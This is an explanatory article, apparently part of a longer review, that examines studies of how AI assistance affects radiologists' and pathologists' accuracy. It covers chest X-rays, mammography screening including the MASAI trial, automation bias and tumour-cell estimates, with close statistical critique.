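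Yu and colleagues avoided this with split sampling, measuring skill and gain on separate cases. They took each of a radiologist's unaided X-rays in turn, used it to calculate the gain, and measured skill on the radiologist's other unaided X-rays. Luck on one X-ray is independent of luck on the others, so the noise variance disappears from the top of the fraction. It remains in the bottom and makes the slope too small, so they divided the slope by the estimated share of the variation in measured skill that came from real differences in skill.

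The slope was 0.357 and highly significant when the same cases were used for both measurements. With separate cases it fell to 0.077 (confidence interval −0.097 to 0.251), so nearly four-fifths of the apparent relationship had come from using the same cases twice. The slope for AUROC also shrank, from −0.925 to −0.039.

A weak relationship may remain, since weaker readers did seem to gain more when judging whether an X-ray was abnormal. The slope for that question with separate cases was 0.179 (p = 0.038 after correction for testing fifteen findings).

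Skill predicted accuracy with the AI much better than it predicted gain. Each extra point of unaided error was associated with about 0.75 extra points of error with the AI, so radiologists who were more accurate alone were generally also more accurate with the AI. *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures*, a meta-analysis, found a similar pattern. After adjustment for the type of scan, junior clinicians using AI were still less accurate than senior clinicians using it, although seniority made no clear difference without that adjustment.

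### The size and direction of the AI's errors

The quality of the AI's prediction mattered more than anything Yu and colleagues measured about the radiologist. They sorted the answers by how far the prediction was from the panel's probability, then by whether it was too low or too high.

| Size of the AI's error | Share of answers | Average gain | Gain when the AI was too low | Gain when the AI was too high |
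|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 20 points | 81.9% | +0.679 | +2.483 | +0.398 |
| 20 to 40 | 11.1% | −1.509 | +2.698 | −2.933 |
| 40 to 60 | 5.0% | −3.556 | +2.089 | −5.018 |
| 60 to 80 | 1.9% | −6.569 | −3.560 | −6.968 |
| Over 80 | 0.2% | −16.845 | no cases | −16.845 |

Small gains on the many good predictions roughly cancelled large losses on the few bad ones. The figure of −16.845 comes from only 371 answers, 316 about whether the X-ray was abnormal and 55 about edema (fluid in the lungs). An average X-ray had about 44 readings, so these answers correspond to only about eight images. The trend was also reversed for two findings, bacterial pneumonia and consolidation.

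Predictions that were too low did much less harm than predictions that were too high, and usually helped. This may be because the two errors tend to occur in different kinds of cases, rather than because radiologists are better at resisting low predictions. Suppose the panel puts a finding at 90%, the AI at 60% and the radiologist at 40%. The AI is 30 points too low, but moving toward it brings the radiologist closer to the panel. If the panel instead puts the finding at 5%, the AI at 35% and the radiologist at 10%, the AI is 30 points too high, and moving toward it takes the radiologist further from the panel. Yu and colleagues warn against inferring a mental mechanism from these results, and suggest showing radiologists artificially set predictions to separate the two explanations.

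These results do not help a hospital decide which radiologists should use AI. The hospital cannot know the AI's error on a new patient until someone establishes the right answer, and by then the radiologist has already seen the prediction.

### Does the AI really help some radiologists and harm others?

In Harvard Medical School's *Does AI Help or Hurt Human Radiologists' Performance?*, Pranav Rajpurkar described the finding on AI assistance as "some are helped while others are hurt by it". An even split between gains and losses does not establish this, because chance alone would make about half of the radiologists look better with the AI and half look worse even if it had no effect on anyone.

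Yu and colleagues ranked the radiologists by each one's estimated effect and split them at the median. The lower half lost 0.357 points on average and the upper half gained 0.472. The researchers call this difference significant heterogeneity, with a p-value of about 10⁻³⁴. But splitting any set of varied numbers at its median gives two groups with different averages. If 136 numbers follow a bell curve, the halves will differ by about 15 standard errors, which gives a p-value of around 10⁻³¹, whether the numbers are real effects or noise.

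The results for consolidation show that a low p-value on this test means little. The lower half gained 0.235 points and the upper half 0.245, a difference of 0.01 points on a 100-point scale, yet the p-value was about 10⁻¹⁰.

Yu and colleagues did make an adjustment for noise before splitting the group. They used empirical Bayes shrinkage, which pulls each radiologist's measured effect toward the average:

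adjusted effect = average effect + r × (measured effect − average effect)

Here r is the true variance between radiologists divided by the sum of that variance and the noise variance. If half of the variance is noise, r is 0.5, and a radiologist with a measured gain of 2 points in a group whose average gain is zero gets an adjusted gain of 1 point. Yu and colleagues estimated the true variance by subtracting the average noise variance from the variance of the measured effects.

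Shrinkage corrects the exaggerated range that noise produces, so −1.295 to +1.440 is more believable than the raw range, but it does not test whether radiologists differ at all. The estimate of the true variance is uncertain. Even if there were no true differences, the subtraction would give a positive estimate about half the time, and the adjusted effects would then vary. Neither the paper nor its supplement gives a confidence interval for the true variance or tests it against zero. Splitting the adjusted effects at the median is as circular as splitting the raw ones.

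The published slopes suggest that the adjustment for noise may have been too small. Gain is unaided error minus error with the AI, so after a correct adjustment, the slope of gain on unaided error and the slope of error with the AI on unaided error should add up to about 1. They do for most single findings, including airspace opacity (0.182 + 0.821), but for all findings together they add up to only 0.83 (0.077 + 0.749). This could happen if the calculation treated a radiologist's fifteen answers about one X-ray as independent, when a misreading of the image may affect several of them. If the shrinkage relied on the same noise estimate, the true effects vary less than the published range implies.

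Radiologists probably still differ somewhat in how much they gain from AI. When they judged whether an X-ray was abnormal, their skill on one set of X-rays predicted their gain on others, which noise alone would rarely produce. Radiologists also respond to AI differently in practice. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, the study of pulmonary embolism, female radiologists were 6 percentage points less likely than male radiologists to override the AI when it detected a clot. These different responses may not lead to different gains, however, and the researchers had not yet estimated the AI's effect on accuracy.

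A more direct test would measure each radiologist's gain on half of the X-rays and check whether it predicted their gain on the other half. Yu and colleagues do not report one, so their results do not establish how much radiologists differ or identify any particular radiologist whom the AI harms.

### Confidence as a predictor

Reviewers need to judge when to trust the AI over themselves, so knowing their own accuracy might help them use it. Caplin, Deming and colleagues tested this experimentally in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI* (2024; published in *Management Science* in 2026). They asked 732 people recruited online to judge how likely the person in each of 160 photographs was to be over 21. Two-thirds of the participants saw an AI's estimate of this probability for half of the photographs. The AI was more accurate than 94% of people working alone.

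Caplin and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it was on the right side of 50%. A participant's confidence in an answer was the probability they gave to the side they chose, so answers of 20% and 80% both express 80% confidence. The calibration score was the negative of the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so higher scores are better. Someone who is 75% confident on average and right 65% of the time scores −10. The researchers measured accuracy and calibration on photographs without AI and measured the AI's effect on different photographs, which avoids regression to the mean.

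The AI raised accuracy by 6.9 percentage points on average, from 65.5%. The people who gained most were those who did poorly without it and knew they did. People whose unaided accuracy was one standard deviation higher gained 2.16 points less, at the same calibration, and those whose calibration was one standard deviation higher gained 1.35 points more, at the same unaided accuracy.

Accuracy and confidence scores from a limited number of photographs are noisy, and the noise could create a false link with calibration. Caplin and colleagues therefore measured each trait twice, on two random halves of the photographs, and used one measurement to correct the other. The estimates grew to −4.82 for accuracy and +1.84 for calibration.

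It is less clear that calibration itself matters. Almost 80% of the participants were overconfident, and if two overconfident people are equally accurate, the less confident one is better calibrated. The result could therefore mean that less confident people defer more to an AI that is usually better than they are. When the AI was right, more confident people gained 2.52 points less from it per standard deviation of confidence. When it was wrong, they seemed to lose 1.93 points less, but that difference could be due to chance. There were too few underconfident participants to show whether they would gain from becoming more confident.

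### Martin's reanalysis of the radiologists

Martin, who also worked on the photograph experiment, applied the same measures to all 227 radiologists. An answer counted as correct if the radiologist's estimate and the panel's were on the same side of 50%. To avoid regression to the mean, Martin left out one X-ray at a time and calculated both traits from the others, as Yu and colleagues had done. Accuracy across the fifteen findings was 90.1% without the AI and 90.6% with it.

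When Martin analysed the two traits together, each additional standard deviation of unaided accuracy went with a gain 0.685 percentage points smaller, and each additional standard deviation of calibration went with a gain 0.493 points larger. The table shows what the main coefficients from both studies imply for people one standard deviation above or below average on each trait.

| | Predicted gain, photographs | Predicted gain, X-rays |
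|---|---|---|
| Less accurate, well calibrated | +9.7 | +1.7 |
| Less accurate, poorly calibrated | +7.0 | +0.7 |
| More accurate, well calibrated | +5.4 | +0.3 |
| More accurate, poorly calibrated | +2.7 | −0.7 |

The order is the same in both studies, but the effects on radiologists are much smaller. Only accurate radiologists with poor calibration would be expected to do worse with the AI. They are uncommon because accuracy and good calibration tend to go together. Martin's coefficients imply a correlation of about 0.7.

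That correlation also explains why neither trait predicts much alone. Accurate radiologists have less to gain, but they also tend to be well calibrated, which goes with larger gains. The two tendencies partly cancel unless the analysis separates them. Martin's additional checks show how much the result depends on such choices:

| Analysis | Radiologists | Accuracy | p-value | Calibration | p-value |
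|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both traits together | 227 | −0.685 | 0.005 | +0.493 | 0.026 |
| Accuracy only | 227 | −0.339 | 0.052 | – | – |
| Calibration only | 227 | – | – | −0.009 | 0.960 |
| Designs 1 and 2 only | 192 | −0.654 | 0.026 | +0.393 | 0.132 |
| Design 2 only | 33 | −0.412 | 0.004 | +0.153 | 0.302 |
| Design 3 only | 35 | −0.697 | 0.052 | +0.812 | 0.009 |
| Cases read with clinical history | 227 | −0.509 | 0.032 | +0.263 | 0.239 |
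| Equal weight for each radiologist | 227 | −0.704 | 0.015 | +0.501 | 0.054 |
| Other radiologists' readings as the standard | 227 | −0.746 | 0.002 | +0.671 | 0.001 |
| Subsample resembling Yu and colleagues' | 140 | −0.431 | 0.195 | +0.337 | 0.246 |

Both associations keep the same sign whenever the analysis includes both traits, but the evidence for calibration is fragile. It is strongest in design 3, where radiologists may have gained partly from looking at each X-ray a second time. The association with calibration loses statistical significance without design 3, and also when Martin measures calibration instead by comparing the radiologists' probabilities with how often findings were present. Martin did not preregister the analysis and chose the main specification after the data were public. In an earlier version, Martin described the result as a replication of the photograph experiment,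 but in the November 2026 version he reports only associations.

The accuracy measure also has a weakness: it favors radiologists who report few findings. By the panel's standard, the fifteen findings were present only about 6% of the time across all the X-rays. A radiologist who called every finding absent would be right about 94% of the time, more often than the average participant. Some of the "less accurate" radiologists may be cautious readers who accept extra false alarms to avoid missing disease. Their larger gains on this measure would not necessarily make them better doctors.

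Even a solid association would not show that improving calibration makes AI more useful. *Want to Improve Worker Performance With AI?*, a summary by INFORMS, the publisher of *Management Science*, recommends that employers start by helping staff understand their strengths and weaknesses. The photograph experiment did not test such training. *Are You Really Sure?* (2024) comes closer, because it tried to improve some participants' calibration and compared them with others who had no such help. Only the group with help was more accurate with the AI than the AI was alone. But that group was already more accurate than the other before seeing the AI's advice, so better use of the AI explains at most part of the difference.

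### How far the findings disagree

Yu and colleagues conclude that skill does not reliably predict how much radiologists gain from AI assistance, while Martin reports that less accurate radiologists gain more. Their estimates differ less than their conclusions. In both analyses, weaker radiologists gained slightly more, but the relationship was not significant at the 5% level when skill was the only trait considered.

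Much of the remaining difference between the two analyses comes from what they measured. Yu and colleagues scored the distance between probabilities, so moving from 10% to 30% on an absent finding counts as a loss. The same move makes no difference in Martin's analysis, because both answers are below 50%. Yu and colleagues also use "calibration performance" to mean the size of a radiologist's probability errors, not the gap between confidence and accuracy, which they did not test.

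The 140-radiologist subsample neither confirms nor contradicts the association with calibration. With fewer radiologists, the estimates are less precise, and the confidence interval for calibration, from −0.232 to +0.905, includes both zero and the full-sample estimate. Martin took the subsample from a list supplied with Yu and colleagues' code and could not verify that it matched their sample.

The disagreement is even smaller in practice. Martin's coefficients and the correlation between the traits imply that predicted gains average half a percentage point, with a standard deviation of about half a point. Most radiologists would have a predicted gain of between 0 and 1 point. A hospital that withheld the AI from everyone with a predicted loss would be acting on small differences in an uncertain estimate. Yu and colleagues recommend measuring each radiologist's response directly, on cases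 that resemble the hospital's own patients, although this takes many cases per person.

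## Mammograms: what correct and incorrect prompts do to readers of different skill

In the chest X-ray experiment, the size of the AI's error predicted how much radiologists gained or lost from its help better than anything about the radiologists themselves. Breast-screening researchers have tested the effect of AI errors more directly, by choosing cases that an AI got wrong or by planting wrong advice. Wrong advice misled readers at every level of experience, and usually misled the least experienced most. Even so, AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings in MASAI, a large Swedish trial in which the AI sorted mammograms by risk and marked suspicious areas.

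A mammogram is an X-ray image of the breast. In a screening programme, a reader (usually a radiologist) decides from the images whether to recall each woman for further tests. European programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next scheduled screening.

### Computer-aided detection

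Computer-aided detection (CAD), an older technology, marks suspicious spots on a mammogram so that readers do not overlook them. US regulators approved one CAD tool, ImageChecker, in 1998.

A mark from early CAD software carried little information, because most mammograms had at least one. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, a study of 120 cases, the software marked an average of 2.8 spots per case and flagged 82% of the cancer-free cases. With its help, 17 of 19 radiologists detected more cancers, but all 19 also recalled more women. The share of cancers detected rose from 32.2% to 42.1%, and the share of cancer-free cases recalled from 16.9% to 23.9%. The same marks affected some radiologists far more than others, with increases in recall rate ranging from 5% to 94%.

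Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*, looked for differences in how computer prompts affected readers, using an experiment that had found no significant average effect. Fifty professionals had each read 180 mammograms, 60 of them with cancer, once with the prompting software ImageChecker and once without.

Povyakalo and colleagues measured each reader's discriminating ability as the share of cancers recalled without CAD minus the share of cancer-free cases recalled. A reader who cannot tell the two apart scores 0, and a perfect reader scores 1. The 50 readers scored between 0.37 and 0.76. They measured each cancer's difficulty as the share of readers who missed it without CAD. The researchers fitted a regression on both measures to see where CAD seemed to help or harm, then used the result to group the readers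 and the cancers.

| Share of cancers detected | 45 easier cancers | 15 harder cancers |
|---|---|---|
| 44 less discriminating readers, without CAD | 89.8% | 29.3% |
| 6 most discriminating readers, without CAD | 92.2% | 40.4% |
| CAD alone | 82.2% | 26.7% |

With CAD, the 44 less discriminating readers detected 1.6 percentage points more of the easier cancers (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8), or about 32 more detections in 1,980 readings. The six most discriminating readers detected 14.5 points fewer of the harder cancers (3.4 to 25.7), or about 13 fewer detections in 90 readings.

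The software tended to miss the same cancers that people did. It correctly marked only 4 of the 15 harder ones, so a skilled reader who had noticed something faint may have taken the lack of a mark as a sign that nothing was there. Two follow-up experiments by the same group support this explanation. They used many cancers that CAD had failed to mark correctly, and radiologists detected significantly fewer cancers with CAD than without it.

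The evidence that CAD harmed the best readers in particular is weaker. Povyakalo and colleagues chose the cutoffs between groups after seeing where the effects were largest, and only six readers were in the top group. They found no significant effect in either the cancers that CAD had marked correctly or those it had marked incorrectly. Regression to the mean is also a problem, because the same unaided readings helped set both a reader's ability score and the baseline for measuring CAD's effect. The researchers dismissed this possibility because ability and sensitivity were only weakly related (p = 0.08). But the six readers started 11 points above the others on the harder cancers. If that lead had been pure luck, losing it would account for most of the 14.5-point drop.

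Lehman and colleagues (2015) studied CAD in routine US practice, using more than 625,000 digital mammograms read by 271 radiologists at 66 facilities, according to Kaiser Permanente Washington Health Research Institute's *Computer-aided detection does not improve breast cancer screening* (2015). Clinics had paid for CAD, but it did not improve accuracy overall or in any of the subgroups of women examined. The study was observational, and its averages could hide differences between radiologists.

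### Wrong suggestions planted on purpose

Current AI systems are much more selective than CAD, so readers have more reason to trust them. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested what happens when that trust is misplaced. They asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast imaging findings that helps doctors decide what to do next. The radiologists saw a suggested category for each mammogram and believed it came from an AI, but the researchers had chosen it. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

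RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, gives the group sizes.

| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

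When the AI's suggestions were correct, inexperienced, moderately experienced and very experienced radiologists were almost equally accurate. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists were more than twice as accurate as the inexperienced ones, but still got most of the cases wrong. The inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high. On the study's measure of this tendency, the average was 4.0 for the inexperienced, 2.4 for the moderately experienced and 1.2 for the very experienced.

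None of the radiologists read the mammograms without suggestions, so we cannot tell how much of the gap in accuracy comes from right suggestions helping and how much from wrong ones hurting, or whether the cases with wrong suggestions were harder. If the percentages apply to the 40 test cases, the inexperienced radiologists were right on about 62% of them overall (0.7 × 79.7 + 0.3 × 19.8) and the very experienced on about 71%. The suggestions would therefore have helped an inexperienced radiologist who was right 55% of the time alone and harmed one who was right 70% of the time.

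These results cannot predict performance in a clinic, because the researchers chose how often the AI's suggestions were wrong. If 5% had been wrong and the radiologists had responded in the same way, the inexperienced would have been right about 77% of the time and the very experienced about 80%. The advantage of experience would have shrunk from 10 points to about 4.

### How an AI changes where readers look

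*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) did include unaided readings. The researchers recorded the eye movements of ten readers from the UK's national screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers judged 60 mammograms without AI, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI from Lunit. The AI scores suspicious areas from 0 to 100, and the readers saw a mark on every area that scored at least 10. The researchers chose the cases so that the AI was wrong on nearly half of them, missing the cancer in 14 and marking something harmless in another 14.

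On the 14 cancers the AI missed, the median reader's sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%, or from about ten cancers to five or six. The readers' eyes also settled on fewer points per second, 0.44 instead of 0.47. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) attributes the missed cancers to reduced search when the AI had not highlighted the right area. But the rate of eye movements fell by only about 6%, while the readers missed nearly half of the cancers they had found before. They may also have looked at some of the cancers and dismissed them because the AI had not marked them.

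On the 14 cancer-free mammograms that the AI falsely marked, readers' specificity rose from 21% to 39% with the AI, the opposite of what automation bias would predict. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one of these cases, in which six of the ten readers wrongly marked an area for recall when they worked alone, but only two did with the AI. The AI's highest score for the image was 35 out of 100. A reader who was already worried about a spot might reasonably find that score reassuring, even though the researchers counted the mark as a false alarm.

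Alternatively, the readers may have become less inclined to recall anyone by the second session, which would lower sensitivity and raise specificity. Because every reader worked without AI first, the design cannot separate the effect of the AI from that of the order. The exact percentages are also uncertain because there were only ten readers and 14 cases of each kind.

AI makers could reduce missed cancers by showing marks at lower scores, but readers would then have more marks to check. AuntMinnie reports that the median reading time was 25 seconds for cases with no marks and 34 seconds for those with four or more. The researchers therefore recommend reducing missed cancers without adding marks, which would require a more accurate AI.

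Radiologists can look closely at less of a mammogram and still read it more accurately. Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), tracked the eyes of 12 radiologists who read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer. With AI, the radiologists looked closely at 9.5% of the breast area instead of 11.1%, but spent 5.4 seconds instead of 4.4 on the area that contained the cancer. Their AUROC rose from 0.93 to 0.97. Concentrating on the AI's marks helps readers when the marks are usually in the right place, but it also makes them less likely to find a cancer the AI didn't mark.

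### Reading first, and seeing the AI's reasons

An obvious safeguard is to have radiologists form their own opinion before they see the AI's. Filippo Pesapane, a radiologist at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan, led a 2026 experiment on this, described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive*. Six breast radiologists each read 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart. They read them first alone, then with an AI's recommendation, and finally with the recommendation and a heatmap of the areas that had influenced it most. Without telling the radiologists, the researchers made 30% of the recommendations wrong but plausible by shifting them one category.

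The radiologists saw half of the altered recommendations before making their own decision and half afterwards. The table shows how often they followed them.

| | AI recommendation only | With heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| AI shown before the radiologist's decision | 36.1% (65 of 180) | 17.8% (32 of 180) |
| AI shown after the radiologist's first reading | 33.9% (61 of 180) | 17.2% (31 of 180) |

Having radiologists form their own opinion first made almost no difference. The two rates measure slightly different things, because the first may include mistakes that the radiologists would have made alone, while the second counts only correct first readings that they changed. This makes the result more discouraging, since radiologists abandoned a correct opinion in about a third of all the altered cases.

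The heatmaps appear more useful, but their effect is uncertain. Every radiologist saw them in the last session, after reading the same mammograms twice, so practice may explain part of the improvement. The odds of following wrong advice fell by about 60% based on the raw counts, but by about 40% based on the researchers' statistical model. A heatmap might help radiologists notice that the AI is reacting to something irrelevant, but it only shows where the AI found its evidence, so they still have to judge what the area contains.

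The two least experienced radiologists followed 41.7% of the wrong recommendations they saw first, compared with 30.0% for the two most experienced. The difference is in the same direction as in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, but it adds little evidence because each group had only two people. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, an earlier pilot study in mammography, found no significant difference in errors by experience. Attempts to influence radiologists' attitudes toward AI beforehand made no significant difference either.

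The AI and heatmap together raised accuracy from 86.2% to 90.1% on the 70% of cases with unaltered recommendations. If every altered recommendation the radiologists followed with a heatmap cost them a correct answer, their accuracy on the altered cases fell by about 17.5 points. By this rough estimate, the 3.9-point gain outweighs the loss only if fewer than about 18% of recommendations are altered. The researchers altered 30%, so under the same assumption the radiologists would have been better off without the AI.

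Written explanations can make wrong advice more convincing. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes a study in which Jiyoung Song and colleagues at Seoul National University Hospital asked ten readers to diagnose 100 chest imaging cases with help from a language model. One set-up used GPT-5, which received radiologists' written descriptions of the images and was right 76% of the time, while the other used GPT-4o, which received the images themselves and was right 27% of the time. Both models explained each suggestion, and the researchers rated the quality of the explanations.

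Better rationales made readers less likely to reject a correct suggestion (odds ratio 0.79) but more likely to accept a wrong one (odds ratio 1.71). An odds ratio of 1.71 would raise a 30% chance of accepting a wrong suggestion to about 42%. In one case, a patient had a rare, benign-sounding tumour of the lining of the lung. The model suggested a different cancer with a rationale rated 4 out of 5, and four of five readers accepted the suggestion. In another case, three of five readers first missed a fungal infection, but all five got it right after reading the model's explanation.

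Expertise made readers less likely to accept wrong suggestions, with an odds ratio of 0.54, which would lower a 30% chance of accepting one to about 19%. More confident readers also accepted fewer wrong suggestions, though the effect was weaker. The quality of a rationale is therefore a poor guide to whether it is right, and less expert readers are less able to check it in other ways.

### The MASAI trial

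These experiments included far more cancers and AI errors than would occur in a screening programme. MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested an AI on women who came for routine screening at four Swedish sites between April 2021 and December 2022. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes how it worked.

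A computer randomly assigned each woman's mammogram to standard reading by two radiologists or to AI-supported reading. In the AI group, a system called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each mammogram that scored 1 to 9, and two read each of the 7.2% that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the AI also marked suspicious areas, but the marks stayed hidden until the radiologist turned them on, which radiologists were instructed to do at the end of the reading.

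The same sixteen radiologists read mammograms for both groups, and rolled a die before each session to decide which group's to read. Differences in skill between the groups' radiologists therefore cannot explain the results. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final outcomes after two years of follow-up.

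| | AI-supported screening | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The increase in cancers found at screening is well established (ratio 1.29, 95% confidence interval 1.09 to 1.51), and it came with only seven more false alarms. The increase also seems to have grown during the trial. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives interim results for the first 80,033 women, when the detection rate was about 20% higher in the AI group than in the standard group (6.1 per 1,000 against 5.1). Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists may have learned to work with the AI and come to trust it more, but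 the change could also be due to chance.

The evidence on interval cancers is less clear than some accounts imply. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), based on a release from *The Lancet*, reports a 12% reduction. But the confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the true effect could be anything from a large reduction to a modest increase. The trial set out to test whether interval cancers rose by more than 20%, and found that they did not.

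Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers, so at least 65 of the extra cancers would probably not have come to light within two years under standard screening. Some of these would have appeared at a later screening, when they might have been harder to treat. Others might never have caused harm, in which case finding them led to unnecessary treatment. Most of the extra cancers were small invasive ones that had not spread to the lymph nodes, and the AI group did not have more low-grade in situ cancers, the kind most likely to be harmless. This suggests that earlier detection is the main explanation, but results from later screening rounds will be needed to confirm it.

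These cancers also affect the comparison of sensitivity, which is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the number of interval cancers. Adding 65 detected cancers to the standard group would raise its sensitivity from 73.8% to 77.9% with no change in its 93 interval cancers. So about four points of the 6.7-point improvement come from cancers that would not otherwise have appeared within two years, and the rest comes from the uncertain reduction in interval cancers.

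### Why sorting can work when readers are misled

An AI that sometimes misleads radiologists can still benefit a screening programme if its errors are rare enough and the radiologists would have missed many of the same cancers without it. Data from Norway allow an estimate of this for MASAI. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* ran MASAI's version of Transpara on past mammograms. Transpara gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening and to 45.0% of the interval cancers. If the same shares held in MASAI's standard group, its 355 cancers would divide roughly as follows.

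| | AI score of 10 | AI score of 1 to 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Found at standard screening | 228 | 34 |
| Interval cancers | 42 | 51 |

Falsely reassuring scores can do harm mainly among the 34 cancers in the top right cell, because radiologists had already missed the 51 below it. In Taib and colleagues' experiment, when the AI missed cancers that readers had found alone, the readers then missed about 45% of them. If low scores misled radiologists as badly, they would miss about 15 of the 34. To make up for this, they would have to find 15 of the 42 interval cancers that the AI scored 10. That is demanding but plausible, since the estimates in ecancer's report suggest that radiologists could have spotted 20–30% of all interval cancers on the earlier mammogram, or about 19 to 28 of the 93.

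This calculation uses figures from different countries and kinds of study, so it shows only that the two sets of findings can fit together. It also doesn't account for the loss of the second reading on mammograms with low scores, where a second radiologist might have caught some of the 34. But those second readings take a lot of time and find few cancers. By these estimates, about 1 in 14 women with a score of 10 had cancer, compared with about 1 in 580 of the rest. Dropping the second reading for the larger group accounts for nearly all of the reduction in workload.

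The scores also help radiologists decide how to handle an ambiguous finding. Suppose a faint shadow is five times as common in women with cancer as in women without it. A woman with the shadow would have about a 28% chance of cancer if she were in the high-risk group, but less than 1% if she were in the low-risk group. Radiologists should recall the first woman and might reasonably clear the second. Hernström and colleagues showed the scores for this reason, and call the intended influence a "beneficial bias". The example overstates the difference if the AI's score already reflects the shadow. The chest X-ray radiologists seem to have ignored this kind of overlap.

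The radiologists recalled only 38.9% of the women the AI placed in the top 1% of risk, although their instructions were to recall these women unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. Since most women with high scores did not have cancer, overruling the AI kept false alarms down. It does not protect against a missed cancer in the low-risk group, where the AI has given the radiologist no finding to question.

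MASAI tested the sorting, the scores and the marks together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Hiding the marks until the end of the first reading may have helped, but the Milan experiment gives little reason to think that this alone stops radiologists from following wrong advice. The trial also reports totals for groups of women, not for individual radiologists, so some of the sixteen radiologists may have become less accurate with the AI while the radiologists as a whole improved. All but two had more than five years' experience, and less experienced radiologists might do worse when they alone read a mammogram that the AI has wrongly scored as low-risk.

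Other programmes do not show the AI's result to the first readers, so a low score cannot mislead them. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, in which two radiologists read each mammogram this way. Any mammogram above a set risk score went to a consensus meeting, even if neither radiologist had found anything suspicious. Hernström and colleagues report that this study and one in Hungary found only 4–5% more cancers with one radiologist plus AI than with standard double reading. They suggest that MASAI's larger increase may come from letting radiologists see the AI's scores and marks as they read, or from differences in the software. No trial has compared the two arrangements directly.

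The balance between gains and losses may also change when a clinic updates its AI. In the Norwegian data, a newer version of Transpara gave 93.5% of the cancers found at screening a score of 10, which would cut the 34 cancers at risk in the table to about 17. It did no better on interval cancers. In an editorial that Hall quotes, radiologist Paola Clauser warns that readers who are used to an AI performing well may not notice when an update makes it worse, and she recommends that each hospital regularly test its system on a separate set of local cases. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that many Swedish regions have begun to introduce AI-supported screening.

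## Pathology: AI advice under time pressure

Pathologists who see an AI's advice usually become more accurate and agree with each other more. But agreement can also rise without accuracy if they all move toward the same wrong answer. Time pressure may make this worse by leading experts to rely more on the AI. In an experiment with 28 pathology experts, when they gave up a correct judgment for wrong AI advice, their estimates were further from the truth under a ten-second countdown than without one. The countdown did not make them give up correct judgments more often.

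### What a pathologist judges

Pathologists examine thin slices of stained tissue under a microscope or as scanned images. Depending on the case, they decide whether a growth is cancer, which type it is, how aggressive it looks or what share of the cells are tumour cells.

That share matters because genetic tests need enough tumour DNA in the sample. If a pathologist overestimates it, the test may miss a mutation and the patient may get the wrong treatment. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) gives several reasons why experts' estimates vary. The figure is a share of cells, not of area, and cells differ greatly in size. If tumour cells take up three times as much room as the others, a sample with 25% tumour cells looks half tumour. Counting the cells would be more accurate but takes too long, so pathologists estimate by eye, with little formal training and no standard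 procedure.

### Estimates against the clock

Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 experts, 25 of them pathologists, to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 images. The experts first worked alone, then judged the same images two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. Half of the images in each round had a ten-second countdown. The AI was a real cell detector, very accurate on about half of the images and wrong by varying amounts on the rest.

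When there was no countdown, the experts' average error fell from 13.6 percentage points without the AI to 11.7 with it. When there was a countdown, it fell from 15.3 to 12.2. Time pressure therefore seemed to increase error less with the AI than without it, but that difference could be due to chance.

To count overturned judgments, the researchers used a cutoff of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA sequencing. An estimate was correct if it fell on the same side of the cutoff as the true share. In 38 of the 560 assisted estimates, or about 7%, an expert who had been right alone switched to the wrong side, matching the AI. In another 29, correct advice moved an expert from the wrong side to the right one. So when experts switched sides to match the AI, they lost more correct answers than they gained, even though their estimates became more accurate on average. For example, if the true share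 is 27%, an estimate that moves from 40% to 24% gets much closer to it but crosses to the wrong side of the cutoff.

Rosbach and colleagues call the 7% an automation bias rate. It is a share of all assisted estimates, including those where the AI was right or the expert had already been wrong. The experts therefore abandoned more than 7% of the correct judgments that the AI contradicted. Even so, the rate alone does not show that they gave the AI too much weight.

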